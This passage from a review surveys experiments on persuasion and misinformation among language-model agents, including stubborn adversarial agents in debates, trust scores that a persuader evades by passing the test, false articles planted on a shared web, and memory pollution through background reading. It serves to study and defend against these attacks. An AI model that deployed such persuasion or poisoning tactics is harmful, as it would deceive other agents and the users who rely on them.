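A stronger model can also shape a group's choice when nobody argues. In *Who Is the Influencer*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a naming game, in which agents try out labels until the group settles on one. The labels were random strings of letters, so none was correct. Each group had 24 agents, eight from each of three models in the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Every agent remembered the last 20 labels it had heard, and the researchers filled this memory at the start with its model's label. At each step, one randomly chosen agent gave a label and another added it to its memory.

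In all seven families, the population settled most often on the strongest model's label. In the four families tested with only two models in equal numbers, the larger model's label won 67% to 83% of games. In a mix of three similar-sized models from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of games, not far from an even split.

Minegishi and colleagues explain this by how consistently each model follows its memory. Suppose 12 of an agent's 20 remembered labels are the same. An agent that copied labels at random from memory would give that label 60% of the time, but stronger models give the majority label more often than its share. They therefore keep repeating their own label while others begin to drift. The researchers give each model a strength w for this tendency and describe how labels spread with an equation. For two labels, it reduces to

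$$\frac{dx}{d\tau} = x(1-x)\left[w_S x - w_W(1-x)\right]$$

Here x is the share of answers using the stronger model's label, τ is time, and w_S and w_W are the strengths of the stronger and weaker models. The stronger model's label spreads if

$$x > \frac{w_W}{w_S + w_W}$$

The fitted strengths for the largest and smallest Gemma 4 models were 3.44 and 2.52, which puts the threshold at about 42%. From an equal start, the larger model's label should usually win. But a single agent among 24 starts with about 4% of the answers, so the equation predicts that its label will disappear unless its model is more than 23 times as strong as the others'. The largest Gemma model was less than 1.4 times as strong as the smallest. A strong model also follows the majority more closely once other agents' labels fill its memory, so the tendency that helps it lead an evenly divided group should also make it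 conform when outnumbered.

The equation's predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.65 in the Gemma games. Minegishi and colleagues suspect that larger models follow their memory more consistently because of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the input, which generally improves with size. The result applies most directly to groups choosing a file format or a naming rule, where any option will do.

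### Resistance to persuasion

More capable listeners often resist persuasion better when questions have a correct answer. In Zhao and colleagues' grid of seven models, weaker listeners were clearly easier to mislead, while the persuader's ability made less difference. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of capability, because a weaker model's correct answers probably include more lucky guesses, which are easier to give up. Letting the listener reason before it answered lowered the persuader's success by 3.4 points on average, or by 10.4 when the persuader included its own reasoning.

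*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast among six models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest, 82.5% of belief changes came after the first persuasive message, while GPT-4o-mini was the most resistant. But GPT-4o-mini gave up 71% of its correct answers to knowledge questions in Tan and colleagues' tests, so a model that resists persuasion in one setting may not resist it in another.

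Larger models were no harder to persuade on contested opinions. Nogueira and colleagues had Opus 4.6, playing the user, argue each side of 38 topics in separate conversations, and counted how often the assistant ended on whichever side the user took.

| Developer | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6: 37% | Haiku 4.5: 8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 76% | GPT-5.4-mini: 66% |
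| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 87% | Gemini 3.1 Flash: 87% |
| Maritaca | Sabiá-4: 92% | Sabiazinho-4: 79% |

The OpenAI models differed by only four topics, but Opus gave way on 14 topics and Haiku on three. Haiku was much harder to persuade than Opus, although it was also the less effective persuader. Kimi K2, a large model, also gave way on only 24% of topics. Nogueira and colleagues attribute such differences to training, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate any particular training method. Giving way on a disputed policy is also different from accepting a falsehood, though a few topics, such as evolution and vaccine safety, do have a scientific consensus.

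A model's consistency is a poor guide to how well it resists persuasion. In Laustsen and colleagues' tests, the models that gave the same answer most reliably when alone tended to be the most susceptible. On the sarcasm task, Gemma-3-27B nearly always repeated its first label, but it gave the same label to more than 90% of texts when that label was correct for only about half. Its consistency reflected a bias towards one label rather than knowledge, and the model was easily persuaded to change its answer.

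Resistance can also depend on whether a model's input includes its own earlier answer. Llama-3.3-70B had an influence of only 0.13 on Qwen2.5-72B in the sarcasm task. Removing Qwen's first answer and explanation from its input raised the figure to 0.76, while keeping both models' labels but removing their explanations raised it to 0.53. Removing Llama's own answer from its input had little effect on Llama, so keeping a record of each agent's reasoning may protect some models but not others.

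None of these experiments used the flagship models of late 2026. The newest models that argued with each other were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others available by spring 2026. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash took part in the naming games, but they exchanged only meaningless labels, so their results are little evidence of how they would handle a false argument.

### Groups of mixed strength

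A strong persuader is most dangerous among listeners that can't check its claims. In Nilayam and colleagues' debates, a hostile gpt-oss-120b roughly halved the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B agents on hard maths but had almost no effect on GPT-4.1. Khan and colleagues found that an equally strong opponent can reduce this danger in debates before a weaker judge.

But weaker agents don't always defer to a stronger one. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams fell 6% to 41% short of their best member's performance, even when the other members knew who the expert was. They tended to compromise between views instead of following the expert, especially in larger teams. Compromising also gave them some protection against hostile members.

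Weak agents can also harm stronger ones without trying to mislead them. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reports on honest debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Alone, these models answered 83%, 56% and 34% of general knowledge questions (MMLU) correctly. The table shows majority-vote accuracy (%) before and after two rounds of debate.

| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | Grade-school maths |
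|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |

Accuracy fell on all three tasks when two stronger agents debated with one Mistral agent. When the stronger agents were GPT-4o-mini, the losses were small enough to be due to chance. When they were Llama, the group lost 7 to 8 points, but three Llama agents debating each other also lost 3 to 4 points, so only about half of the mixed group's loss can be due to Mistral.

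Mistral could have done this without being a good persuader. Wynn and colleagues found that agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Replacing a Llama agent with one that is usually wrong more often leaves a correct agent with no other agent that shares its answer. Telling the agents that they would score a point for each correct answer didn't reduce these harmful changes, and in many cases increased them.

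Training a small model to persuade makes it a greater threat, as Ju, Sun and colleagues found when they ran debates between the 3-billion-parameter P-RL and 9-billion-parameter agents. Even without such training, a smaller model can influence a larger one more than the larger one influences it. On the sarcasm task, gpt-oss-20b had an influence of 0.58 on Llama-3.3-70B, while Llama's influence on it was only 0.11. Laustsen and colleagues then switched the two models' answers and explanations, so that each saw its own as the other's. Llama's susceptibility fell to 0.43 and gpt-oss's rose to 0.39, which suggests that gpt-oss had been more influential largely because it wrote more convincing explanations. An operator who vets agents by size or test scores could therefore admit one that can overturn the judgement of a much larger model.

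## Lone persuaders in groups of people and groups of models

If a small model can overturn the judgement of a much larger one, influence must depend on more than ability. Psychologists found the same in people decades ago, in experiments where actors changed what others said without offering any arguments. The actors' success depended heavily on whether they stuck to their answer. A later equation from the social sciences shows why sticking to an answer is so effective, and researchers have now tested the equation on groups of language models.

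### One person against a majority

In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, members of a group said which of three lines matched another line in length. All but one of them were actors, and on some trials the actors all gave the same wrong answer. The real subject answered after hearing most of the others. According to *The power of social influence*, Asch's 123 subjects gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those trials, and the average across 44 close replications was 25%.

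Other accounts put Asch's figure at about 32%. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that this leaves 68% of answers independent, although about three-quarters of subjects went along with the group at least once. When one actor gave the correct answer, conformity fell from 32% to 5%, according to FORRT's *Conformity*. A persuader therefore gains a lot if it can keep an honest agent from hearing anyone who shares that agent's view.

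### A minority that keeps to its answer

Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux reversed Asch's design in 1969 by putting the actors in the minority. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes this experiment and its successors. Groups of six first took a test showing that everyone had normal colour vision, then named the colours of slides that were all blue but varied in brightness. Two of the six were actors. In some groups the actors called every slide green, and in others they called two-thirds green and the rest blue. Moscovici and Lage repeated the experiment in 1976 and added groups with four actors. The table shows how often the real participants said "green".

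| Year | Actors among the six | Actors always said green | Actors sometimes said green | No actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2 | 8.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 1976 | 2 | 10.1% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 1976 | 4 | 40.2% | 12.1% | 1.2% |

A minority measurably changed what people said only when it was consistent. A majority also had more than three times as much influence when it was consistent, and it remained about four times as influential as a minority. Participants who had faced a consistent minority began to see green earlier when they later judged shades between blue and green on their own.

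Moscovici argued that a minority that won't compromise creates a conflict the others can't ignore. Because the minority seems committed, the others start to consider whether it might be right. Repetition alone isn't enough. In a 1974 experiment by Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki, some actors said "green" for bright slides and "green-blue" for dim ones, or the reverse. They seemed more confident than actors who always said "green", and had more influence on participants' answers. Mugny found in 1982 that political minorities won more open agreement when they softened their language without changing their position.

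These minorities usually had two or more members. When Moscovici and Personnaz tested a lone actor in 1980, participants' public answers hardly changed. The researchers reported a hidden effect on the colour people saw after a slide disappeared, but later studies failed to reproduce it. In *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm*, Martin found similar shifts whether a majority or a minority had said "green", which fitted the simpler explanation that people were paying closer attention.

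### Why refusing to move gives an agent power

Friedkin and Johnsen published a model in 1990 of how people revise their opinions in a group. Each agent has an opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, it mixes its own starting opinion with the average of the others' current opinions, which get a weight of w:

$$x_i(t+1) = (1-w)\,x_i(0) + w \times \text{average of the others' } x(t)$$

Let 0 mean full confidence in the right answer and 1 full confidence in the persuader's target answer. Four honest agents start at 0, while the persuader starts at 1 and stays there. Each honest agent takes the average of the other four agents' positions, so the persuader's position has a weight of one quarter.

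If w is 0.8, the honest agents move to 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2 in the first round. In the second, each hears three agents at 0.2 and one at 1, which average 0.4, so it moves to 0.32. The honest agents stop moving when their opinion x satisfies

$$x = w \times \frac{3x+1}{4}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad x = \frac{w}{4-3w}$$

The table shows their opinion for three values of w.

| Weight on others' views | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Settles at |
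|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 |

When w is 1, nothing ties the honest agents to their starting view, and one persuader eventually brings all four to its own position, even if they pay it no special attention. If the persuader averaged the others' opinions as they do, all five would settle at 0.2, the average of their starting opinions. Because it doesn't, only the honest agents move, and each one that shifts pulls the others in the same direction. In Choi and colleagues' counting model, an agent that kept repeating one answer drew the others towards it in much the same way.

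If each agent votes for the answer it considers more likely, the vote stays the same until w exceeds 0.8, when all four honest agents switch together. With n honest agents, the threshold is w = n/(n + 1), which is 0.9 for nine agents. A larger group is therefore harder to sway, unless its members give their own starting views no weight.

Truth and the quality of arguments matter in this equation only if they change the weights. A stubborn agent has the same power whether its answer is right or wrong. Making honest agents more attached to their first answers protects those that start out right, but it also makes those that start out wrong harder to correct.

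### Stubborn neighbours

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, tested whether this equation describes how models behave, using a fuller version in which an agent also gives weight to its own current opinion and can trust some neighbours more than others. The agents were not told about the equation. Over ten rounds, they discussed multiple-choice questions about common sense and choosing software tools, and in each round they stated how likely they thought each option was to be correct. One agent was instructed to defend a randomly chosen wrong option.

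The equation, fitted to these statements afterwards, explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' opinions, depending on the model and the questions. When fitted only to rounds up to the seventh, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. That was a fairly easy test, because opinions usually settled before the tenth round, so predicting no further change might also have done well.

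The persuader's position in the communication graph made a large difference. Abedini and colleagues took questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without a persuader, and measured how often an honest agent that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. In groups of six where all agents read each other's messages, this happened 33% of the time. In star-shaped groups, where the outer agents could exchange messages only with a central agent, it happened 65% of the time with the persuader at the centre and 24% with it at the edge.

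The five-agent example above gives the same order. With w at 0.8, honest agents settle at 0.5 when everyone reads everyone. If the persuader is at the centre of a star, the honest agents hear nobody else and settle at 0.8. If it is at the edge, it can reach the others only through the honest agent at the centre, and the honest agents average about 0.33. A team run by an orchestrator has this star shape, so an attacker does the most harm by taking over the orchestrator.

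Larger groups generally resisted better, though size helped less when the persuader was at the centre. Instructions to be stubborn and persuasive also protected honest agents, except those running on Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, which stayed highly vulnerable.

Abedini and colleagues' main defence is a trust score. Before the debates, the operator asks every agent ten questions with known answers and squares its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right has a score of 0.64. The operator then attaches the scores to the agents' messages and tells the agents to follow their most trusted peers rather than the majority. The table shows how often honest agents were misled, averaged over the three arrangements. In the last two columns, the persuader knows when it is being tested and answers correctly.

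| Model | No defence | Trust score | Trust score, persuader passes test | Same, with later spot checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The score worked well against a persuader that failed the test, but a persuader that passed did far more damage than it would have with no defence. The model hardest to mislead without a defence, gpt-oss-120b, became the easiest, probably because it was following its instruction to defer to the trusted agent.

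Spot checks, in which the operator updated the scores on a random fifth of later questions, repaired much of this damage, but three of the five models were still worse off than with no defence. The checks require questions with known answers, and a persuader that lied only about the decisions it was targeting could keep a good score.

### Faster shifts than the equation predicts

In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) tested how a stubborn minority affects other agents' political opinions. Fifty agents running on a small Llama 3.2 model discussed a topic for ten rounds, and each could read everyone else's opinion and reasons. Opinions ranged from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Most agents started at −1, 0 or 1 and could move by at most one step per round, while up to ten were fixed at +2. The table shows how far the other agents moved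 on average, beside the researchers' result from the Friedkin–Johnsen equation with w set to 0.5.

| Fixed agents | Equation | AI regulation | Vaccine mandates | Immigration limits | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

The models moved much further than the equation predicted, mostly in the first three rounds. But on three of the four topics, they drifted towards agreement even with no fixed agents, so part of the shift came from the model's own bias. Subtracting that drift leaves a shift of 1.1 to 1.5 points with ten fixed agents, more than twice what the equation predicted.

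Berjawi and colleagues assumed the value of w instead of estimating it from the models, so the gap doesn't show that the equation is wrong. On AI regulation, where the models barely drifted on their own, a w of about 0.8 would produce the observed shift with two fixed agents, and a w of about 0.95 would produce it with six or more. The other agents apparently gave little weight to their starting views, and even less as the number of fixed agents grew. They may have had little reason to keep those views, which the researchers had assigned at random.

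The agents' written reasons also came to resemble those of the fixed agents, even in groups whose opinions had moved only moderately. Someone reading the discussion could therefore overestimate how much the group agreed. The smallest minority in the experiment had two members, and opinions on climate action shifted slightly less with that minority than with none, so the experiment provides little evidence about a lone persuader.

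### Tipping points

In the equation, a stubborn agent's influence is a matter of degree, but conventions, such as which name to use for something, can change suddenly. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with a naming game like the one Minegishi and colleagues later ran with unequal models. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last few turns.

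Once a whole population had used one letter for a long time, the researchers added agents that always chose the other. If there were enough of these committed agents, everyone switched. With fewer, the population settled into a mixture of the two letters.

The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely between models. One agent among 48, or 2%, was enough with Llama-3-70B, while Llama-2-70B populations could require 67%. Llama-3.1-70B populations sometimes abandoned a convention without any committed agents.

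Much of this variation came from a preference for one letter that agents developed only in groups. Agents with no memory chose Q and M about equally often, but after a few turns they responded differently to the same successes and failures depending on the letter, and populations usually settled on M. This preference helped committed minorities that promoted M and hindered those that promoted Q. The lone agent that converted 47 others therefore succeeded in large part because of the letter it promoted.

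For people, Ashery and colleagues cite a tipping threshold of 25%, which Centola and colleagues found in a similar coordination experiment in 2018. Theoretical estimates range from 10% to 40%, and estimates from studies of real social change range from 0.3% to 40%. The ranges for people and language models overlap so much that neither group is clearly easier to tip. In any case, an agent that switches letters to match its partner is coordinating sensibly, not being persuaded of something false.

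### Are models easier to sway than people?

Some results seem to show that models are more easily swayed than people. On Ko and colleagues' story questions, five unanimous peers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy more than Asch's actors lowered that of his human subjects. Making one of the five peers honest restored only 11 points of accuracy, whereas a single ally prevented most of the errors among Asch's subjects. But GPT-4o was told to draw on its peers' answers, which came with reasons, while Asch's subjects only had to report what they saw and heard no reasons from the actors.

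The experiments on minorities differ just as much. Moscovici's actors named a colour that people could see was wrong, while Abedini and colleagues' persuader had ten rounds to argue about questions that nobody could settle by looking. Comparing the 8% of answers that were "green" with the 33% of cases in which an honest agent gave up a right answer therefore can't show whether people or models are more susceptible.

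A fairer comparison would give groups of people and groups of models the same task. Shao (2026) did this with 100 recorded discussions of the Wason selection task in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*. People see four cards and a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", and must say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The correct choice is the cards showing the vowel and the odd number, but most people get it wrong. Shao replaced each participant with an agent that started from that person's first answer, and ran all the agents on one DeepSeek model.

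In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, the people ended in full agreement 51% of the time. The agents did so 85% of the time in the model's ordinary mode and 96% when it reasoned at length first. They agreed on right answers more often than the people did. In the ordinary mode, they also agreed more often on wrong answers, in 32% of all 100 groups compared with 13% for the people.

Shao then ran the groups without letting the agents see one another's messages. In the ordinary mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, and agreement on a wrong answer fell from 32% to 5%, so the messages had caused most of the agreement. In the reasoning mode, the agents still agreed 91% of the time, presumably because copies of one model tend to solve a puzzle the same way. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with ordinary words, reasoning-mode groups agreed almost every time, and 74% of all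 groups agreed on a wrong answer.

The replay suggests that dissent is less likely to survive in a group of models than in a group of people, at least on this puzzle. It doesn't measure susceptibility to a persuader, because no member of either kind of group was trying to mislead the others. The difference may depend on the task. In a small follow-up about the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 people in five groups, the agents held on to their starting opinions more firmly than people did.

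In a questionnaire, He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, asked people and models how they would act in situations such as negotiations and everyday decisions. People's answers were generally closer to the accommodating end of the scale, and the models' closer to the assertive end. This might suggest that models are harder to sway than people, but a model that describes itself as assertive may still give way in a real exchange, and the questionnaire did not test whether either would accept a false claim.

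He and colleagues also had 12 people play Werewolf with models, one person and seven models at a time. In this game, two secret "wolves" try to avoid detection while the others discuss whom to vote out. The wolves won 8 of 10 games when one of them was a person, compared with 9 of 20 in a similar set-up with only models. People may deceive models better than other models do, but with so few games the difference could also be chance. In games between models, the more accommodating models won more often overall, and teams of wolves did best when made up of such models, so a deceiver may do better by blending in than by pushing hard.

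Persistent models also reduced agreement in mixed groups of people and models. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and models describe an abstract shape to a random partner and compare descriptions in each of 40 rounds. When a third of the players were models told to keep their own descriptions, the group's final descriptions were 9.6% less alike than with ordinary models. But the models' influence on the ideas in those descriptions, relative to their influence on the wording, more than doubled. When models were instead told to adopt their partners' wording, agreement was about the same as with ordinary models, but the models lost much of that influence.

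People at first resisted copying partners they thought were AI, but they copied them more as the models' descriptions came closer to what most of the group was saying.

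## How false claims spread and outlast the agent that planted them

A false claim can reach new readers after the agent that planted it stops talking, because agents keep notes, store old conversations and publish pages that other agents find by searching. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving an invented product, the Xiaomi Smart Band Rowan, and agents running on GPT-5.5.

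The persuader published an article saying that Xiaomi had released the Rowan wristband in China in 2022. An honest agent searched the group's shared web and found the article alongside two pages about real Xiaomi wristbands. The agent answered that it was uncertain because no independent source supported the claim. By the next round, two other honest agents had accepted the claim and published articles repeating it. When the first agent searched again, all three results were about the Rowan. It accepted the claim and published an article too.

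A false claim can keep circulating when one agent asserts it and another accepts it, saves it in memory and republishes it, because other agents then find the copy and treat it as new evidence. Yu and colleagues also describe a real case from 2026, in which paid services filled the Chinese web with articles about a smart wristband that didn't exist, and several AI assistants recommended it.

### A falsehood planted in one model

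Ju, Wang and colleagues first described this danger in 2024. Their persuader is the edited agent discussed earlier, which states a planted falsehood as fact, for example that the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays football.

They first tested how easily a single, unedited model accepts such a falsehood. Vicuna, a model with 7 billion parameters, gave the false answer to 1.5% of questions when asked directly. This rose to 48% when its input stated the false answer, and to 87% when the input also included supporting evidence that Vicuna had made up. The invented evidence mattered less for the other two models. It raised Llama 3's acceptance from 76% to 91%, while Gemma accepted 96% of the falsehoods without any evidence.

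Five agents, one of them edited, then discussed each question for three rounds. Afterwards, the honest agents gave the false answer 22% to 51% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. Insulting or harmful falsehoods spread less, to between 10% and 18% of answers. Honest Vicuna agents gave the false answer less often in larger groups, 42% of the time in groups of five and 29% in groups of ten.

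The discussion also changed the edited agent. On one set of questions, the edited Vicuna agent gave the false answer 99% of the time when alone but 63% after talking to the others. An agent instructed to deceive wouldn't have changed its answers like this, so an edited agent may be easier to correct. The edited Llama 3 agent's rate of false answers hardly changed on the same questions (from 81% to 80%), but it fell from 73% to 44% on the other set.

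To test whether the falsehoods would last, Ju, Wang and colleagues stored 1,000 of these conversations and had honest agents answer questions while seeing only excerpts retrieved from them. On one set of questions, agents that retrieved ten excerpts gave the false answer 40% to 51% of the time, compared with 38% to 51% for agents that had just finished the discussion. Reading the excerpts therefore misled agents about as much as taking part in the conversation. On the other set, the stored conversations had less effect on two of the three models.

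### Invented claims on a shared web

Yu and colleagues tested ten models with 540 invented claims. Each group had one persuader and five honest agents, all running on the same model. They shared a small simulated web that at first held only real pages, none of which mentioned the claim's invented subject. The persuader posted a message and an article, and the group then interacted for ten rounds. In each round, every honest agent saw the top three search results, its neighbours' messages and its own notes. It then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain, and rewrote its notes. If it accepted the claim, it also published an article supporting it.

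The table shows how often models accepted a claim when asked alone and after ten rounds, averaged over three communication graphs. The last column shows how often agents recommended the invented item in a follow-up with 260 of the claims. Each agent recommended three items from a category, such as three members of a pop group to follow.

| Model | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted after ten rounds | Recommended the invented item |
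|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 85.0% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 67.5% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% | 15.6% |

Across all ten models and the three graphs, final acceptance ranged from 34% to 96%. Larger models weren't reliably safer, since Qwen3-32B accepted more claims than Qwen3-8B. For most models, the graph made little difference to how many agents finally accepted a claim, probably because every agent could search the same web.

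The strongest models accepted far fewer false claims when the persuader was a weaker model. In a test on 100 of the claims, Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the persuader and other models as the honest agents, with every agent reading every other agent's messages. Opus 5 agents accepted 10% of the claims from Qwen3-8B, compared with 47% from an Opus 5 persuader. GPT-5.5 agents accepted 31% from Qwen3-8B, compared with 52% from a GPT-5.5 persuader. But Llama-3.1-8B agents accepted more claims from Qwen3-8B (81%) than from a Llama-3.1-8B persuader (65%).

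### What kept the claims alive

In Yu and colleagues' persistence test, the persuader stopped after round 4, but its articles stayed on the web and the honest agents kept their notes. Over the next five rounds, acceptance of the false claims by Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B agents changed by less than one percentage point at each of four levels of plausibility. When the persuader stayed active, acceptance ended at most 2.6 points higher.

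The articles explain much of this. Qwen3-8B agents accepted 85% of claims when they could only search the web, but 28% when they could only read one another's messages. Acceptance was 88% with just one invented article among ten search results. By their own standards, then, the agents would have had good reason to keep believing a claim as long as they could find the articles. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have kept believing it from their notes alone.

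The honest agents' own articles barely raised acceptance of the false claims. Acceptance was 83% when they never published and 84% when they published every time they accepted a claim. The persuader published in every round, so there were plenty of false articles either way. Republishing may matter more for models that hesitate at first, as the GPT-5.5 agent did over the Rowan, but Yu and colleagues made these comparisons only with Qwen3-8B.

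They also tested four defences with Qwen3-8B. Two were in place from the start, and two were added after round 5, when the persuader had already stopped.

| Defence | Honest agents accepting the claim | Claims that all five accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official source" label on the real pages | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| One article refuting the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
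| Correction sent to every honest agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The label probably failed because the real pages didn't mention the invented thing, so even an agent that trusted them had no reason to reject the claim. The refuting article did address the claim, but agents had to find it among the articles supporting the claim. Every agent received the broadcast correction, which said that a review had found the claim false.

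Both of the more effective defences require someone to know which claim is false. Yu and colleagues also didn't test a false correction. Agents that abandon a false belief because of an official-looking notice might abandon a true one just as readily, which would give an attacker who could send such notices another way to mislead them.

### When believing a report is reasonable

It may be reasonable to accept some of these claims. People often believe that a company has released a product because they read one article about it, and a model can't know about products launched after its training. Yu and colleagues didn't include true claims about unfamiliar things, so an agent that rejected everything new would have scored perfectly. A high acceptance rate could therefore reflect either gullibility or just a willingness to learn from what the model reads.

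The results for the least plausible claims seem to answer this objection. Yu and colleagues class 135 of the claims as impossible because each breaks a law of physics, a rule of logic or mathematics, or an institution's explicit rules. Four Qwen models still accepted 82% of these on average, compared with 98% of the most plausible claims.

But at least one of the "impossible" claims describes something that could happen. This claim is that a 2024 paper identified the largest prime number and claimed that no prime exists above it. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime, but someone could write a paper claiming there is. An agent could accept that the paper exists without believing its conclusion. A Gemini 2.5 Flash agent rejected the claim, citing Euclid. If many of the impossible claims are reports of this kind, the 82% figure overstates how often agents believed something that couldn't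 be true.

Counting a copied article as a second source is harder to defend. In another trial, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent at first didn't accept that Amazon had a division called Project Bindweed, because only one source mentioned it. One round later, it found a second article that opened with the same sentence as the first. The agent then accepted the claim, saying that "two independent sources" confirmed it. Of the three neighbours whose messages it had read, two were still uncertain and the third was the persuader. The agent's standard was sensible, but it failed to notice that the second source was a copy. Rules for admitting claims to shared memory could catch this mistake.

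### Memories without a source

An agent's notes can preserve a falsehood even when the original text is gone. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this in OpenClaw, an open-source system for personal assistants that run continuously. The assistant checks sources such as email, news and forums at regular intervals without being asked. What it reads enters the same session as its conversation with the user, who may never see that material.

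The researchers built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted posts recommending software with a known security flaw, risky financial products or academic papers that didn't exist. Comments under each post agreed with it. Five assistants, all Claude Haiku 4.5 but with different personalities, read the posts in the background and then did unrelated work. At the end of the session, the user asked them to save what they had learned. The table shows the results of 45 runs for each request, including how often the assistant followed the bad advice in a new session.

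| User's request | Saved the false advice | Followed it in a new session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Jot down anything interesting | 27% | 18% |
| Save everything important | 64% | 42% |
| Review the session and save useful findings | 91% | 76% |

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call the process "source laundering". The assistant saves the advice without a reliable record of where it came from, and later presents it as its own knowledge. Allowing web searches in the new session lowered the figure from 76% to 42%.

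These posts were easy to notice because the researchers had directed the assistant to them. When the false post was one of twenty in a feed, the assistant saved it in only 29% of runs and followed it in 18%, even with the strongest request. The experiment used a version of OpenClaw from January 2026, and the developers have since proposed a change that removes some background activity from the session's record.

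Models differ greatly in how much of a falsehood survives in a summary. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. A group of agents argued for the same plausible wrong answer to each question. The tested agent then answered either in the same conversation or later, when it had only a summary of that conversation. The table shows how many of its originally correct answers became wrong.

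| Model | Same conversation | Later, from a summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 85% |

GPT-5 recovered almost completely, while Claude 3.5 Haiku kept nearly all its errors and Llama-3.1-8B made more. A summary might help by removing persuasive detail, or hurt by turning an argument into a plain statement of fact. The whole group pushed the wrong answer, so we can infer little from the results about how well a single persuader's claim would survive.

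Xu and colleagues also tested groups with scripted roles, including an expert who endorses the wrong answer and a doubter who comes to accept it. They report that GPT-5 lost 31% of its correct answers in these conversations but only 1.7% when it worked from a summary. The 1.7% figure conflicts with their error rates. GPT-5 got 18% of the questions wrong by itself, so losing 1.7% of its correct answers could bring its errors to at most 19%, but they report 39%.

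In Xu and colleagues' ordinary groups, GPT-4o's losses fell from 46% to 18% when it was told to settle on an answer from its own knowledge before considering the group's answer. A similar reminder hardly helped Yu and colleagues' agents. This may be because Xu and colleagues counted only questions the model could already answer, while Yu and colleagues used a newly invented product that no model could know anything about.

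### When each agent has part of the truth

Sometimes the members of a group have to combine what each has seen to find the answer. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) built 120 stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Each of five agents plays a character who saw only some of the moves, but together they have enough information to work out where the object ended up. Exactly two of them know its final location. Both tell the truth in one version of each story, and one of them lies in the other version.

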